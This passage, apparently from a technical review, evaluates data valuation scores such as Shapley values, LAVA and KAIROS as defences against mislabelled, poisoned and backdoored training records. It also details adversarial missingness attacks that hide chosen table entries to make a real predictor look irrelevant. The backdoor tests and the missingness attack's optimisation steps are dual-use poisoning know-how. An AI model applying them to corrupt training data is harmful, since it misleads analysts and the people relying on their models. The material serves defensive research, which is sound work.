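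Most tests of Shapley values as a filter use randomly chosen errors. Ghorbani and Zou changed the labels of 600 out of 3,000 emails, 100 out of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 out of 1,000 clothing images, and trained a different kind of model on each dataset. They inspected the records in order from lowest value to highest, using 1,000 separate records for validation. Data Shapley found the wrong labels soonest in all three cases. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers but was close to random inspection on the emails and clothing. The paper plots these results without giving exact detection rates. In another test, on photographs of dogs and fish, the values of corrupted images fell as the researchers added more noise.

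They also tried the method on 1,155 pictures of seven types of skin lesion from a web image search, some of which they expected to be mislabelled or irrelevant. They scored these against expert-labelled pictures, deleted those with negative values, and gave the more valuable ones more weight in training. Accuracy on separate expert-labelled pictures rose from 29.6% to 37.8%, though some of that gain may come from the reweighting.

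*Scalability vs. Utility* compares leave-one-out and Shapley values. For a KNN model, every record outside the K nearest to a validation point has a leave-one-out value of zero, so leave-one-out can only rank those K. The paper proves that, under a mild assumption about the data, KNN-Shapley correctly ranks any two training records by how much they would add, on average, to a random dataset. It also considers differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. It proves that both scores then shrink towards zero as the training set grows, and that the upper limit on leave-one-out values shrinks faster. An upper limit is weaker evidence than the scores themselves, but Shapley values also did better in the experiments. With 10% of the labels wrong in a set of clothing images, all the Shapley methods found the errors faster than the leave-one-out methods,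 and KNN-Shapley was the fastest.

The paper's exact figures come from a related task. The researchers scored 1,000 handwritten digits from one collection against digits from another. Training on all 1,000 gave 31.7% accuracy on the second collection. Training only on those with positive values raised accuracy to 47.0% with KNN-Shapley and 44.9% with Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, but lowered it to 29.4% with leave-one-out.

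*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the widest comparison, covering eleven valuation methods. It took 1,000 training records at a time from nine datasets and corrupted 5% to 20% of them, either by flipping their labels or by adding random noise to their features. An algorithm then split the scores into a high group and a low group, and the benchmark counted every record in the low group as flagged, which removed the need to choose a removal budget. The table gives the overall ratings of six of the methods compared with random scores.

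| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | similar or worse | similar or worse |
| Influence functions | similar or worse | similar or worse |
| Data Shapley | better | better |
| KNN-Shapley | better | better |
| LAVA | similar or worse | much better |
| Data-OOB | much better | better |

Data-OOB trains many simple models on random samples of the data and compares each record's label with the predictions of models that did not train on that record. The poor result for influence functions may not apply to the methods in the previous section, because the benchmark's version trains 1,000 models, whereas Koh and Liang's formula needs one.

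A method can beat random scoring and still make many mistakes. The benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that are bad with the share of bad records found, and equals 1 when both shares are 100%. On a particle-physics dataset with 20% of the labels wrong, Data-OOB scored 0.65, KNN-Shapley came second with 0.53, and random scores got 0.29. If the two shares were equal, KNN-Shapley would have missed about 94 of the 200 wrong labels and flagged about 94 correct ones.

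*LossVal* (2024) also found no single best method. In classification, KNN-Shapley did well on both wrong labels and noisy features. LAVA was best on noisy features, while Data-OOB struggled with them and with regression, where the model predicts a number. The paper's own method, also called LossVal, came first on wrong labels. The best method for wrong labels differs between *Scalability vs. Utility*, *OpenDataVal* and *LossVal*, and each time at least some of the paper's own authors developed it. The more reliable finding is that Shapley methods beat leave-one-out where the papers compare them.

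Random errors, like those in Koh and Liang's spam test, are easier to detect than poison. They are usually spread across the dataset, whereas an attacker can concentrate poisoned examples around one input.

### Backdoored records

*Scalability vs. Utility* includes a test that is closer to a backdoor attack. A model's owner can watermark it by adding special images with chosen labels to the training set. If the model later gives those images the chosen labels, the owner can show that the model is theirs. The researchers used data valuation to find and remove the watermarks. Removing them is an attack on the owner, but the watermark images work in the same way as a backdoor.

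In the main experiment, 10% of the 10,000 images were watermarks and most were handwritten digits. Averaging each image's KNN-Shapley score over the validation set did not separate the watermarks from the digits, because both scored low on some validation images. The researchers therefore took each training image's highest score on any one validation image and removed the images with the lowest maximums. This works because a normal picture of a seven scores high on at least one validation seven by supporting the right answer, while an out-of-place image doesn't score high on any validation image. The maximum score found the watermarks faster than every other method compared, though the paper again gives only curves, not exact rates.

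It makes sense that the average failed, because a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. Its records therefore have little effect on U, and there is no reason to expect them to score below zero. They would score low if the validation set included images with the attacker's pattern and the correct labels, but a defender who had such images would already know about the attack. The maximum score works without those images, but it identifies records that are useless rather than harmful. A clean record of something rare could also have a low maximum if the validation set has nothing like it, and a poisoned image that still resembles its labelled class could have a high one.

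### When discarding low values fails

Studies disagree about whether training on the records with the highest Shapley values beats training on a random selection. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A dataset of n records has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and a model trained on each has its own performance. The Shapley calculation reduces these performance scores to n values, one for each record, so very different sets of scores can produce identical Shapley values.

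In one example, three contributors supply data, and the validation set covers three kinds of input equally. In the first case, each contributor supplies a different kind. In the second, contributors 1 and 2 both supply the same two kinds, and contributor 3 supplies the third. Everyone's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. If the developer can keep only two contributors, any pair gives an accuracy of 2/3 in the first case. In the second, contributors 1 and 2 together still give 2/3, but either of them with contributor 3 gives 1. Because the Shapley values are all equal, the developer can't use them to choose the better pair.

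Wang and colleagues prove that if nothing restricts how performance depends on the training data, no rule that compares two subsets using only their Shapley values can guarantee better results than guessing. They extend the proof to leave-one-out values. The result is about the worst case, so it does not show that Shapley values usually fail.

The same paper gives conditions under which Shapley values succeed. Suppose the dataset contains k clean records and some bad ones, and swapping a bad record for a clean one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the training set. Then the k records with the highest values are the best k to keep. The values are also reliable if each record has a fixed weight and performance depends only on the sum of the weights and never falls as the sum rises. Some simple models meet this condition, including certain kernel methods, which classify an input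 by a weighted vote of similar training records. For other models, Wang and colleagues suggest fitting a function of this form to the measured performance of many subsets. In their experiments, selection by Shapley value tended to work better when the fit was closer.

They also tested selection on datasets with different proportions of flipped labels. With no flipped labels, the records with the highest values did slightly better or worse than an average random selection, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random selections. With many flipped labels, they matched or beat the best random selection. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers measured performance on the same validation set they used to compute the values.

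The guarantee applies to poison that consistently lowers validation performance, such as crude label flipping. It may not apply to a poisoned image with a correct label, since that image may still help the model recognise its class. A removal attack leaves only genuine records. This is closer to the experiment with no flipped labels, in which choosing by Shapley value did about as well as choosing at random.

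Genuine records can also have negative values. Ghorbani and Zou trained a model to identify gender from photographs of faces, using a training set that was 21% female and 5% black, and scored the photographs against a validation set balanced by sex and skin colour. Every photograph with a negative value was of a man, and the most valuable 20% were of women. Deleting the photographs with negative values and reweighting the rest raised accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5%. The scores showed which group was underrepresented in the training set because the validation set was balanced. But a defender who assumed that negative values meant poison would have wrongly flagged photographs of men that nobody had tampered with. In the same paper, one of 22 British health centres had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, apparently because its patients' ages did not follow the usual pattern.

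An attacker can sometimes manipulate the values directly. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers companies that train a model together without sharing their data. To compute Shapley values, a central server asks the companies to retrain on many different subsets. A dishonest company can use improved data when a good result would raise its own value, and degraded data when a bad result would. The attack increased the dishonest company's Shapley value by up to 210%. Since the values must add up to the model's total performance, the honest companies' values fall, and a server that discards low-valued data may then discard theirs. The paper proposes a modified score, Truth-Shapley, under which honest reporting is the best strategy. A defender who holds all the records and does the retraining does not face this attack.

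## LAVA, which scores data by its distance from a clean sample

Shapley values depend on how well models do on the validation set, so they can fail to reveal a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. LAVA, which researchers at Virginia Tech and Princeton published in 2023, measures how far the training set as a whole is from the validation set and scores each record by its effect on that distance. It doesn't train a model on the data it scores. The distance is between two whole datasets, so it also changes when records go missing.

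### Optimal transport

Give each training record an equal share of a total weight of 1, and do the same for the validation records. Optimal transport is the problem of moving the training weight, at the least total cost, until it matches the validation weight. Moving one unit of weight from training record z to validation record z′ costs C(z, z′), which measures how different the two records are. If a plan π moves an amount π(z, z′) between each pair, the distance between the two datasets is the cost of the cheapest plan:

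W = min Σ π(z, z′) C(z, z′)

The plan has to send out all the weight that each training record has and deliver exactly what each validation record needs.

To compare features, LAVA uses the distance between embeddings from a neural network trained on the validation data. Labels are harder, because there is no natural distance between "frog" and "aeroplane". LAVA solves a smaller transport problem for each pair of labels, comparing the features of the training records that have one label with those of the validation records that have the other. The full cost of matching a training record with features x and label y to a validation record with features x′ and label y′ is:

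C = d(x, x′) + c × W(training features with label y, validation features with label y′)

where d is the distance between features and c sets how much labels count. A picture of a frog labelled as an aeroplane is expensive to match with anything. Its features are unlike those of real aeroplanes, and its label is far from that of real frogs.

*LAVA* proves that a model's validation loss is at most its training loss, plus a constant times the distance W, plus an error term. The proof assumes that the loss and the model's output don't change too abruptly, and the error term is small if similar records in the two datasets usually have the same label. Because this is only an upper bound, a model can still do well when W is large. *Get more for less* (2024) uses a similar bound to choose data for fine-tuning language models.

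### Scoring a record

A second calculation gives the same least cost. Assign a number f to each training record and a number g to each validation record, such that f(z) + g(z′) is never more than C(z, z′). These numbers are called dual potentials. They work like the prices of a haulier who charges f(z) to collect a unit of weight from z and g(z′) to deliver it to z′, but can't charge more for any journey than it costs. The most the haulier can earn equals the cost of the cheapest plan:

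W = max (average f over the training records + average g over the validation records)

So f(z) is the rate at which the distance rises as z gains weight. The weights must still add up to 1, which means that any extra weight for z has to come from the other records. LAVA therefore subtracts the average potential of the other N − 1 training records:

score(zᵢ) = fᵢ − (1/(N − 1)) Σ fⱼ, summed over every j except i

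A positive score means that giving the record more weight would increase the distance, so high scores are bad. This is the reverse of the earlier methods, and the discard defence removes the records with the highest scores first.

Suppose nine clean training records and all the validation records have identical features, and an attacker inserts a tenth training record at a distance r from them. The distance between the training and validation sets is then r/10. The inserted record scores r and each clean record scores −r/9, so the defender removes the inserted record and the distance falls to zero.

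The scores are exact only for small changes in a record's weight. In the paper's tests, they predicted the distance exactly for changes up to a limit of about 5% to 25%. Removing a record changes its weight by 100%, and the predictions for removal were approximate but still close.

### Backdoor and poisoning tests

In the main backdoor test, the researchers stamped a square pattern on 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and labelled those 2,500 as aeroplanes. In the main poisoning test, they blended one picture of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs without changing any labels, so that the trained model would classify that cat as a frog. Both tests used 10,000 clean images for validation. The table also includes a second backdoor test, which blended a Hello Kitty picture into images of traffic signs, and a test with random noise. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

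| Test | Bad images | Images removed | Bad images found | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square backdoor | 2,500 | 10,000 | at least 80% | up to 8,000 |
| Hello Kitty backdoor | 1,764 | 5,000 | 100% | 3,236 |
| Cat blended into frogs | 50 | 11,000 | 80% | 10,960 |
| Random noise | 12,500 | under 15,000 | 100% | under 2,500 |

LAVA weakened the square backdoor early in the removals, whereas the other methods had no effect until more than 13,000 removals. On traffic signs, KNN-Shapley needed about 11,000 removals to find all the poison that LAVA found in 5,000. The blended cat was much harder to detect, and the defender had to discard more than a fifth of the dataset to find 40 of the 50 poisoned images. After removal, the model's confidence that the cat was a frog fell below 40%, but frog could still be its top answer among ten classes.

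These results depend on a large clean sample. In a test with wrong labels, halving the clean sample to 5,000 images made little difference, but with 2,000 the defender had to remove half the training set to find 80% of the errors. A defender with that much clean data could instead train a model on it and flag any training record whose label differs from the model's prediction, but LAVA found more bad data when the researchers compared the two methods.

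The score detects records that are unusual compared with the validation set. *LAVA* acknowledges that poison designed to resemble clean data could evade it.

### Larger datasets and unreliable rankings

LAVA stores the cost of matching every training record with every validation record. With 100,000 of each, this takes at least 74 GB of memory, and with a million of each about 7,450 GB. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2024) avoids this by splitting both datasets into batches. It solves a transport problem for each pair of training and validation batches, then another between whole batches. A record's final score is the weighted sum of its scores against each validation batch, where the weight is the amount that the second transport plan moves from the record's batch to that validation batch.

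On 12 GB graphics cards, LAVA ran out of memory on the full CIFAR-10 training set, while SAVA kept working and detected corrupted images about as well as LAVA did on smaller sets. Kessler and colleagues also used SAVA to clean Clothing1M, a collection of more than a million web images with unreliable labels. Removing the images SAVA scored worst raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.0%. Removing images at random left accuracy unchanged, so the gain came from SAVA's choice of images. The errors in this dataset were accidental, however, rather than the result of deliberate poisoning.

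They also correct one of LAVA's theorems. LAVA uses a fast approximation to optimal transport and claims that the approximate solution is enough to recover the exact ranking of records. The proof ignored the rule that a transport plan can't move a negative amount of weight, and it contained an error in the formula for the approximation. The corrected result includes a term from the exact problem, so the approximate solution alone does not generally give the exact ranking.

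Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, criticise LAVA's score because the optimal potentials are not always unique, so two correct solutions can rank the same records differently. The potentials can also shift when a record's weight changes, which LAVA does not account for. In one comparison, only 60 of LAVA's top 100 records were in the true top 100, as measured by leave-one-out.

Their alternative, KAIROS, replaces optimal transport with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance based on average similarity. For features, its score is:

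score(x) = average similarity of x to the validation records − average similarity of x to the other training records

Here a high score is good. A second term penalises labels that disagree with a classifier trained on the validation data. In the KAIROS paper's tests, LAVA did much worse than KAIROS at finding BadNet backdoors in images and poisoned news articles triggered by a writing style. LAVA was slightly better at first on the same kind of blended-image poison as in its own paper. These tests used 300 validation records, compared with 10,000 in LAVA's, which probably explains part of the gap. On film reviews with corrupted words, LAVA needed about 9,000 validation records to match the accuracy that KAIROS reached with 30.

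Since LAVA also did no better than random scoring on wrong labels in *OpenDataVal*, its best-supported use is finding records with unusual features.

### Dropping records in a worked example

No published study appears to have tested LAVA against record dropping, so the answer below, for a simple case, is inferred from its formula.

Suppose the data falls into two regions, A and B, a distance d apart. Records within a region are identical, and labels don't count towards the distance. The validation set is half A and half B. The training set had 50 records from each region until an attacker removed 40 from B.

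The training weight is now 5/6 in A and 1/6 in B. Matching the validation set means moving 1/3 of the weight from A to B, so the distance rises from 0 to d/3. Moving weight within a region is free, which makes the potential of an A record exactly d higher than that of a B record. For one A record, the other 59 records include ten from B, and for one B record they include 50 from A. The scores are therefore:

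- each A record: +10d/59
- each B record: −50d/59

Every A record gets a bad score, although the attacker never touched region A. This is because A records are now too common relative to the remaining B records. If the defender discards 40 A records, ten remain from each region and the distance returns to zero. This partly repairs the damage by restoring the balance between the regions, but only 20 of the original 100 records are left, and all 40 that the defender discarded were honest.

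The repair also depends on how many records the defender discards. Discarding ten A records lowers the distance only from d/3 to 3d/10. Discarding all 50 raises it to d/2, because the training set then contains nothing from A. The defender can avoid discarding too many by recomputing the distance during removal and stopping when it no longer falls.

If the attacker drops all 50 B records, the distance is d/2, but every remaining record has the same potential and scores 0. Discarding A records then changes nothing because no B records remain to gain weight. The distance still shows that the datasets differ, but the training scores do not show how.

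### Repair by reweighting

An experiment in *LAVA* comes close to the partial case. The training set had 5,000 pictures of frogs and 2,500 from each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. The full dataset has 5,000 per class, so this in effect removed half of each of the other nine classes, though no attacker chose the images. Discarding the images that LAVA scored worst raised the model's accuracy, while the other valuation methods didn't raise it steadily and soon lowered it. The paper plots this result without exact figures and doesn't report how many of the discarded images were frogs.

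This is the best available evidence that a discard defence can repair a removal, but it is an easy case because counting the labels would have revealed the surplus of frogs. An attacker who removed one unusual kind of frog would leave a much less visible gap.

The defender could also restore the balance by reweighting records instead of discarding them. In the worked example, this would mean keeping all 60 records and giving each B record five times as much weight. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) does something similar for datasets in which some groups are too common. It compares the training data with a reference sample that has the desired mix of groups, and uses the training potentials to set each record's weight. Common records should have high potentials, as the A records do.

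The paper also describes how this can fail when most pictures in one class share a background with a rare group in another class. Optimal transport can then match the common pictures with the rare ones because of the background, giving the common pictures potentials that are too low. The method prevents this by solving a separate transport problem for each class. LAVA's label cost penalizes such matches but doesn't prevent them.

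Reweighting keeps more data than discarding, but it relies heavily on the few records that remain from the damaged region. The B records in the example are identical, so ten can stand in for 50. Real records differ, so an attacker could leave ten unrepresentative ones, and the defender would multiply their influence by five.

A defender who can obtain more data has a better option. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses LAVA's scores to choose how much data to take from each of several sources so that the mixture suits the validation set. After a removal attack, the same calculation could lead the defender to take more from a source that still has B records, if one exists.

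### Scoring the validation records

Each validation record also has a potential, and *LAVA* defines a score for validation records in the same way as for training records, but its experiments use only the training scores. A high validation score means that the distance would rise if the validation set contained more records of that kind. One would expect this if the training set had too few of them, so a high score might help identify what the training set lacks.

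In the worked example, with 50 validation records in each region, the validation records in B score +50d/99 and those in A score −50d/99. These validation scores are the same if the attacker drops every B record from the training data, in which case the training scores are all zero. The defender can't see the missing records but does have validation records of the same kind.

The table compares the validation score in B with the KAIROS feature score calculated at the same place. Similarity is 1 within a region and 0 between regions.

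| Training data | Distance | LAVA validation score in B | KAIROS score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 A, 50 B | 0 | not unique | 0 |
| 50 A, 49 B | d/198 | +50d/99 | 1/198 |
| 50 A, 10 B | d/3 | +50d/99 | 1/3 |
| 50 A, 0 B | d/2 | +50d/99 | 1/2 |

LAVA's validation score is the same whether one B record is missing or all 50 are. The score depends on how far the weight has to move, while the total distance also depends on how much weight has to move. With the full training set, any score between −50d/99 and +50d/99 is correct. Zhu and colleagues criticise this lack of uniqueness. LAVA's approximation would give zero here because the two regions are symmetrical.

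The KAIROS score grows with the number of missing records, so it is a better guide to the size of the gap. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of similarity, the score is positive in regions where validation data is clearly denser than training data and negative where training data is clearly denser. They use it only to score training records. Statisticians call this kind of local comparison a witness function, and *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) recommends it for showing where two samples differ.

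Neither score can distinguish an attack from an innocent mismatch between the training and validation sets. If someone deliberately balanced the validation set, groups that were always rare in the training data would score highly. An unusual validation record can also score highly under LAVA because nothing in the training set resembles it. Neither method can identify B if the validation set contains no B records.

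*Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) shows that a shortage can be hard to see in a finished transport plan. The paper examines the use of optimal transport to copy labels from one dataset to another, including data on individual cells. When a rare class had too little weight, the plan matched its members to larger classes, and 30 of 33 such cases were confidently wrong. Five detectors run on the output caught the problem in only 10 of 135 evaluations. The most effective fix was to match the class proportions to those of the target dataset, which raised average recall for the affected classes by 0.366. The detectors did not use validation potentials, so these results do not test whether such potentials would reveal a shortage.

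No one appears to have tested whether validation scores can locate records that an attacker has removed. Koyuncu and colleagues ran LAVA on data with hidden values, but used it to decide which training records to discard. A direct test would remove chosen records from a dataset and check whether validation records of the same kind score highest. It would also need to repeat the calculation after random removals of the same size, to measure how high the scores go without an attack.

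## Adversarial missingness: hidden values tested against KNN-Shapley and LAVA

In adversarial missingness, an attacker hides chosen entries to steer the fitted model. It appears to be the only removal attack on which anyone has tested valuation scores directly. Deniz Koyuncu, Alex Gittens, Bülent Yener and Moti Yung introduced the attack in 2023. In 2024 they extended it to the most common ways of handling missing data and tested KNN-Shapley and LAVA as defences.

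### Hiding a cause

The 2023 attack targets causal structure learning, which tries to infer causal relations between variables from data. It produces a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and an equation for each variable in terms of its causes. The attacker hides values to make the analyst learn a graph with one arrow missing. Koyuncu and colleagues assume the analyst treats the hidden values as missing at random and picks the causal model that makes the visible values most probable.

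Their simpler method uses rejection sampling, a standard way to make draws from one distribution look like draws from another. The attacker picks a false causal model that lacks the arrow but is otherwise as close as possible to the true one. For the affected variable and its causes, let Λ(x) be the probability density of the values x under the false model, divided by their density under the true model. The attacker leaves those values visible with probability

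Λ(x) / Λmax

where Λmax is the largest value the ratio can take, and otherwise hides them. Values that suit the false model are more likely to stay visible, so the visible entries look as if the false model had produced them. Koyuncu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, no causal model fits the visible entries better than the false one. The proof requires the two models to agree on how the remaining variables depend on the partly hidden ones.

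If the ratio is very high for a few values, the attacker has to hide most of the others. The alternative method trains a small neural network to choose what to hide and penalises it for how much it hides.

In a simulation with three variables, the network hid 40% of the entries in two columns. The analyst lost the arrow in every run, with all eight combinations of learning algorithm and starting point, but never lost it when the same amount of data was missing at random. In a simulation with six variables, rejection sampling hid 70% of the entries in two columns. Losing that much data is harmful even when the entries are chosen at random, and with one starting point, random hiding removed the arrow as reliably as rejection sampling did.

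The study's real dataset has 853 measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells. When the network hid 51% of the entries for three of the molecules, the arrow disappeared in 70% to 100% of runs. Random hiding removed it in 15% to 65% of runs, except with one algorithm that missed the arrow every time in both conditions, probably because it doesn't find that arrow in the complete data either.

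### The two-level optimisation

The 2023 attack works against only one way of handling missing values, and its practical version assumes that the variables are jointly normal, which rules out yes-or-no outcomes. *Exploiting the Data Gap*, by Koyuncu and colleagues, targets analysts who use complete-case analysis or imputation and then fit an ordinary predictive model.

Choosing individually which entries to hide is impractical, because a table with N records and d columns has 2^(N×d) possible patterns of missing values. The attacker instead learns a rule that sets the probability of hiding an entry based on the contents of its record. In the main experiments, the rule is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Its input is the whole record, including the outcome, and its output is the probability of hiding the value in one particular column.

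Let φ be the parameters of this network and θ the parameters of the analyst's model. Training the network means solving one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over φ: g(θ̃) + λ × (expected share of entries hidden)

where θ̃ is the θ that minimises the analyst's loss on data with gaps chosen by φ

The function g measures how far the analyst's model is from the one the attacker wants, and λ sets the penalty for hiding entries. Each round of training has four steps:

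1. The attacker fits the analyst's model to the data as the current rule would hide it.
2. They measure the distance from their target and add the penalty.
3. They calculate how a small change in φ would move the fitted model.
4. They adjust φ to lower the total.

Step 3 uses the matrix −A⁻¹B, where A is the Hessian of the analyst's loss and B is the derivative of that loss's gradient with respect to φ. Koh and Liang's influence formula does the same calculation for a change in the weight of one record. An attacker can therefore choose which entries to hide using the same mathematics that defenders use to trace a bad prediction to its source. Even the longest training run took less than 30 minutes on a desktop processor.

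The attacker in these experiments wants one coefficient to be zero, so that a feature appears to have no effect on the outcome. They aim to give the other coefficients the values that fit the data best with that one at zero, which are the values the analyst would get by leaving the feature out. The attack therefore lowers accuracy about as much as leaving the feature out would, which is very little if other features carry the same information.

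### Complete-case analysis reweights the records

Step 3 needs the fitted model to change smoothly with φ, but an entry is either hidden or visible. The remedy for complete-case analysis is to work with a large-sample average. Let pᵢ be the probability that record i stays complete and p̄ the average of these probabilities. As the number of records grows, the analyst's average loss approaches a quantity that the attacker can estimate as:

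(1/N) Σ pᵢ L(xᵢ, θ) / p̄

This is a weighted average. A record that stays complete half the time counts half as much as one that is always complete, so the attacker can choose the weights even though they can't alter a value.

Suppose a lender has records of 200 loans:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60 | 40 |
| High income | 40 | 60 |

The attacker hides the incomes of 20 low-income borrowers who defaulted and 20 high-income borrowers who repaid. The lender discards the incomplete records and has 40 left for each combination of income level and outcome, so income no longer predicts repayment. Each record in the two affected groups had a two-thirds chance of staying complete, which gave those records two-thirds of their normal weight. If 40 incomes had gone missing at random instead, the repayment rates would still be about 40% for low-income borrowers and 60% for high-income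 borrowers.

### Imputation keeps the records

Under mean imputation the affected records stay in the analysis with a made-up value. The value depends on which entries in other records stayed visible, so the records are no longer independent of one another and the large-sample argument doesn't apply directly. Koyuncu and colleagues get around this by treating the fill-in value as fixed, then replacing it with the value that the column's mean approaches in a large sample:

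μ = Σ pᵢ xᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here xᵢ is the entry under attack in record i. The analyst's loss becomes:

(1/N) Σ [pᵢ L(record i as it was) + (1 − pᵢ) L(record i with μ filled in)]

The attacker can now influence the fit in two ways, because hiding an entry removes some of the original record's weight and adds an altered record with that weight.

In the lender's case, half of the 160 visible incomes are low and half are high, so the lender fills every gap with the midpoint. Half of the 40 borrowers with filled-in incomes repaid, and the best-fitting line is still flat. With a single feature, records placed exactly at the mean do not change the slope of a straight-line fit, so mean imputation gives the same slope as complete-case analysis.

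With several features, mean imputation and complete-case analysis give different results, because an imputed record keeps its other features and its outcome. If an attacker hides the income figures for expensive houses in rich districts, the analyst's model has to attribute their prices to other features, such as location. This is probably why the attack on mean imputation needs to hide less data than the attack on complete-case analysis.

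Regression imputation predicts each missing entry from the record's other fields. The analyst has to fit the prediction model to the records where that field is visible, which is itself a complete-case analysis of one column. The attacker distorts both the filled-in values and the final model by reweighting those records.

### Making a real predictor look irrelevant

Koyuncu and colleagues illustrate the attack with a simulated dataset of points in two classes. Both the horizontal and vertical coordinates help to predict the class, and the analyst uses mean imputation. The attacker hides the horizontal coordinate of 8.4% of the points. The line separating the classes in the analyst's model becomes horizontal, so the model's predictions no longer depend on the horizontal coordinate. Accuracy falls only from 83.6% to 83.1%.

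The horizontal coordinate now has a p-value of 0.688. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. By convention, analysts call a coefficient significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this analyst would conclude there is no evidence that the coordinate matters.

The main experiments use four public datasets. In each, the attacker targets one feature that is clearly significant in the complete data. The last three columns show what share of that feature's entries each version of the attack hid.

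| Dataset | Outcome | Feature under attack | Mean imputation attack | Complete-case attack | Regression imputation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | House value | Median income | 18.1% | 40.2% | 41.1% |
| Wine | High or low quality | Alcohol | 5.5% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| German credit | Good or bad risk | Instalment rate | 4.5% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Diabetes | Disease progression | Sex | – | 12.5% | – |

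The paper gives the rates as 4.5% to 18.1%, except for the complete-case attack on housing, but the regression attack on housing also falls outside that range. An analyst might well question a dataset that lacks 40% of its income figures, so the attack on housing is less stealthy than the others.

An attack counted as successful if the feature's p-value, averaged over 20 random draws of the missing entries, was above 0.05. Every attack succeeded when the analyst handled missing data in the way the attacker had planned for. As a control, the researchers hid the same share of the same column at random. The feature stayed significant in every case, with an average p-value of at most 0.004, so the damage came from which entries were hidden, not how many.

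The claim that accuracy barely changes holds for three of the four datasets. On wine, for example, the target model gets 72.2% of held-out records right, compared with 72.4% for the true model. The exception is housing, where income is a major predictor of price. Without it, the normalised squared error on held-out records rises from 0.42 to 0.59, so a defender who knew roughly what error to expect would have reason to investigate.

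### Results against MICE

Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), a popular method, resisted the attacks better than any other treatment of missing values. It fills each gap with a prediction from the other columns, adds random variation, and cycles through the columns several times. Under the complete-case attack, income and alcohol stayed significant, with p-values of 8 × 10⁻²⁴ and 0.003. The attack still succeeded on German credit (p = 0.698) and diabetes (p = 0.609), where the original effects were much weaker.

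Even where MICE kept the feature significant, the attack had moved the model most of the way to its target. An analyst who checked only the p-values would have thought the imputation had worked. Koyuncu and colleagues measure the model's distance from the target by summing the absolute differences between the analyst's coefficients and the attacker's, then dividing by the total size of the attacker's coefficients. On housing the result was 0.27 under attack and 1.16 under random hiding, and on wine it was 0.20 and 0.68.

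The researchers ran MICE once for each draw of the missing entries. They acknowledge that the usual practice of imputing the data several times and pooling the results could weaken the attack.

### Treatment effects and partial control

*Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the work, adds an attack on the estimate of a causal effect. The data covers 11,400 pairs of twins who each weighed less than 2 kg at birth. Mortality was 17.69% among the lighter twins and 16.08% among the heavier ones, so being the heavier twin lowered the risk of death by 1.61 percentage points. The researchers imitated an ordinary study by keeping one twin from each pair at random and estimating the effect from the remaining data.

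The attacker wanted the analyst to find that being heavier raised the risk by 10 points. They hid some entries for pregnancy length and the mother's weight gain, and the analyst filled the gaps with the mean. With 7.2% of these entries hidden, four estimation methods gave effects between +7.7 and +10.5 points, although the attacker had planned for only a simple logistic regression. Hiding the same share at random gave estimates between −2.6 and −1.0 points.

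The researchers also hid entries with a probability that depended on the hidden value but was not designed to produce a particular result. The estimates stayed close to the truth, even though this data was also missing not at random. Analysts who know that such gaps can bias their results may therefore still underestimate how much bias a designed pattern can cause.

In practice, an attacker may supply only part of a dataset. When the attacker controlled half the rows, the estimates were between +3.0 and +7.3 points. When the attacker controlled a quarter, three methods gave estimates between +1.5 and +2.3, still with the wrong sign, but the fourth gave −1.5, close to the true value. The paper's claim that the attack consistently reversed the sign is therefore slightly too strong.

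### The valuation test

Koyuncu and colleagues tested the discard defence on two of the four datasets. The attacker used the complete-case method, but the analyst replaced missing values with the mean before scoring the records. The analyst used KNN-Shapley for housing, where the model predicts a number, and LAVA for wine, where it predicts a class. The researchers averaged the results over 20 trials and counted the defence as successful if it brought the average p-value of the target coefficient below 0.05.

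| | Housing with KNN-Shapley | Wine with LAVA |
|---|---|---|
| Feature under attack | Income | Alcohol |
| Entries hidden | 40.2% | 14.9% |
| p-value before discarding | 0.749 | 0.543 |
| p-value after discarding | below 0.05 after 30% | close to 0.1 after 50% |
| Defence successful | yes | no |

On the housing data, the refitted coefficients were still 6 to 7 times closer to the attacker's target than to the true values.

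KNN-Shapley made income significant again without restoring the model as a whole, while LAVA fell just short of the threshold. The 2024 paper concludes that these defences are ineffective, but KNN-Shapley worked by the paper's own criterion.

The phrase "30% of the imputed data" is also slightly ambiguous. It probably means 30% of the whole dataset after imputation, but it could mean 30% of the records with a filled-in value, which would be only about 12% of the dataset. If it means the whole dataset, the analyst discarded more than three times as many wine records as the attacker had tampered with.

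Koyuncu and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025 and changed its title. The 2026 conference version keeps the 8.4% example, the p-value of 0.688 and the range of hiding rates. It gives the example's accuracy loss as 0.4%, which is consistent with the earlier figures after rounding. It no longer calls the valuation defences ineffective or mentions the ratio of 6 to 7. It describes the valuation test in a few sentences and refers readers to an appendix of the extended version for the results. The valuation figures above therefore come from the 2024 paper and do not appear in the peer-reviewed text.

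### What a perfect discard would achieve

The attacker's gaps are visible before imputation, so a defender could simply discard every incomplete record. This is complete-case analysis, and the 2024 paper reports the resulting p-values in a different experiment:

| Attack | Treatment of incomplete records | Income (housing) | Alcohol (wine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case attack | Filled with the mean | 0.749 | 0.543 |
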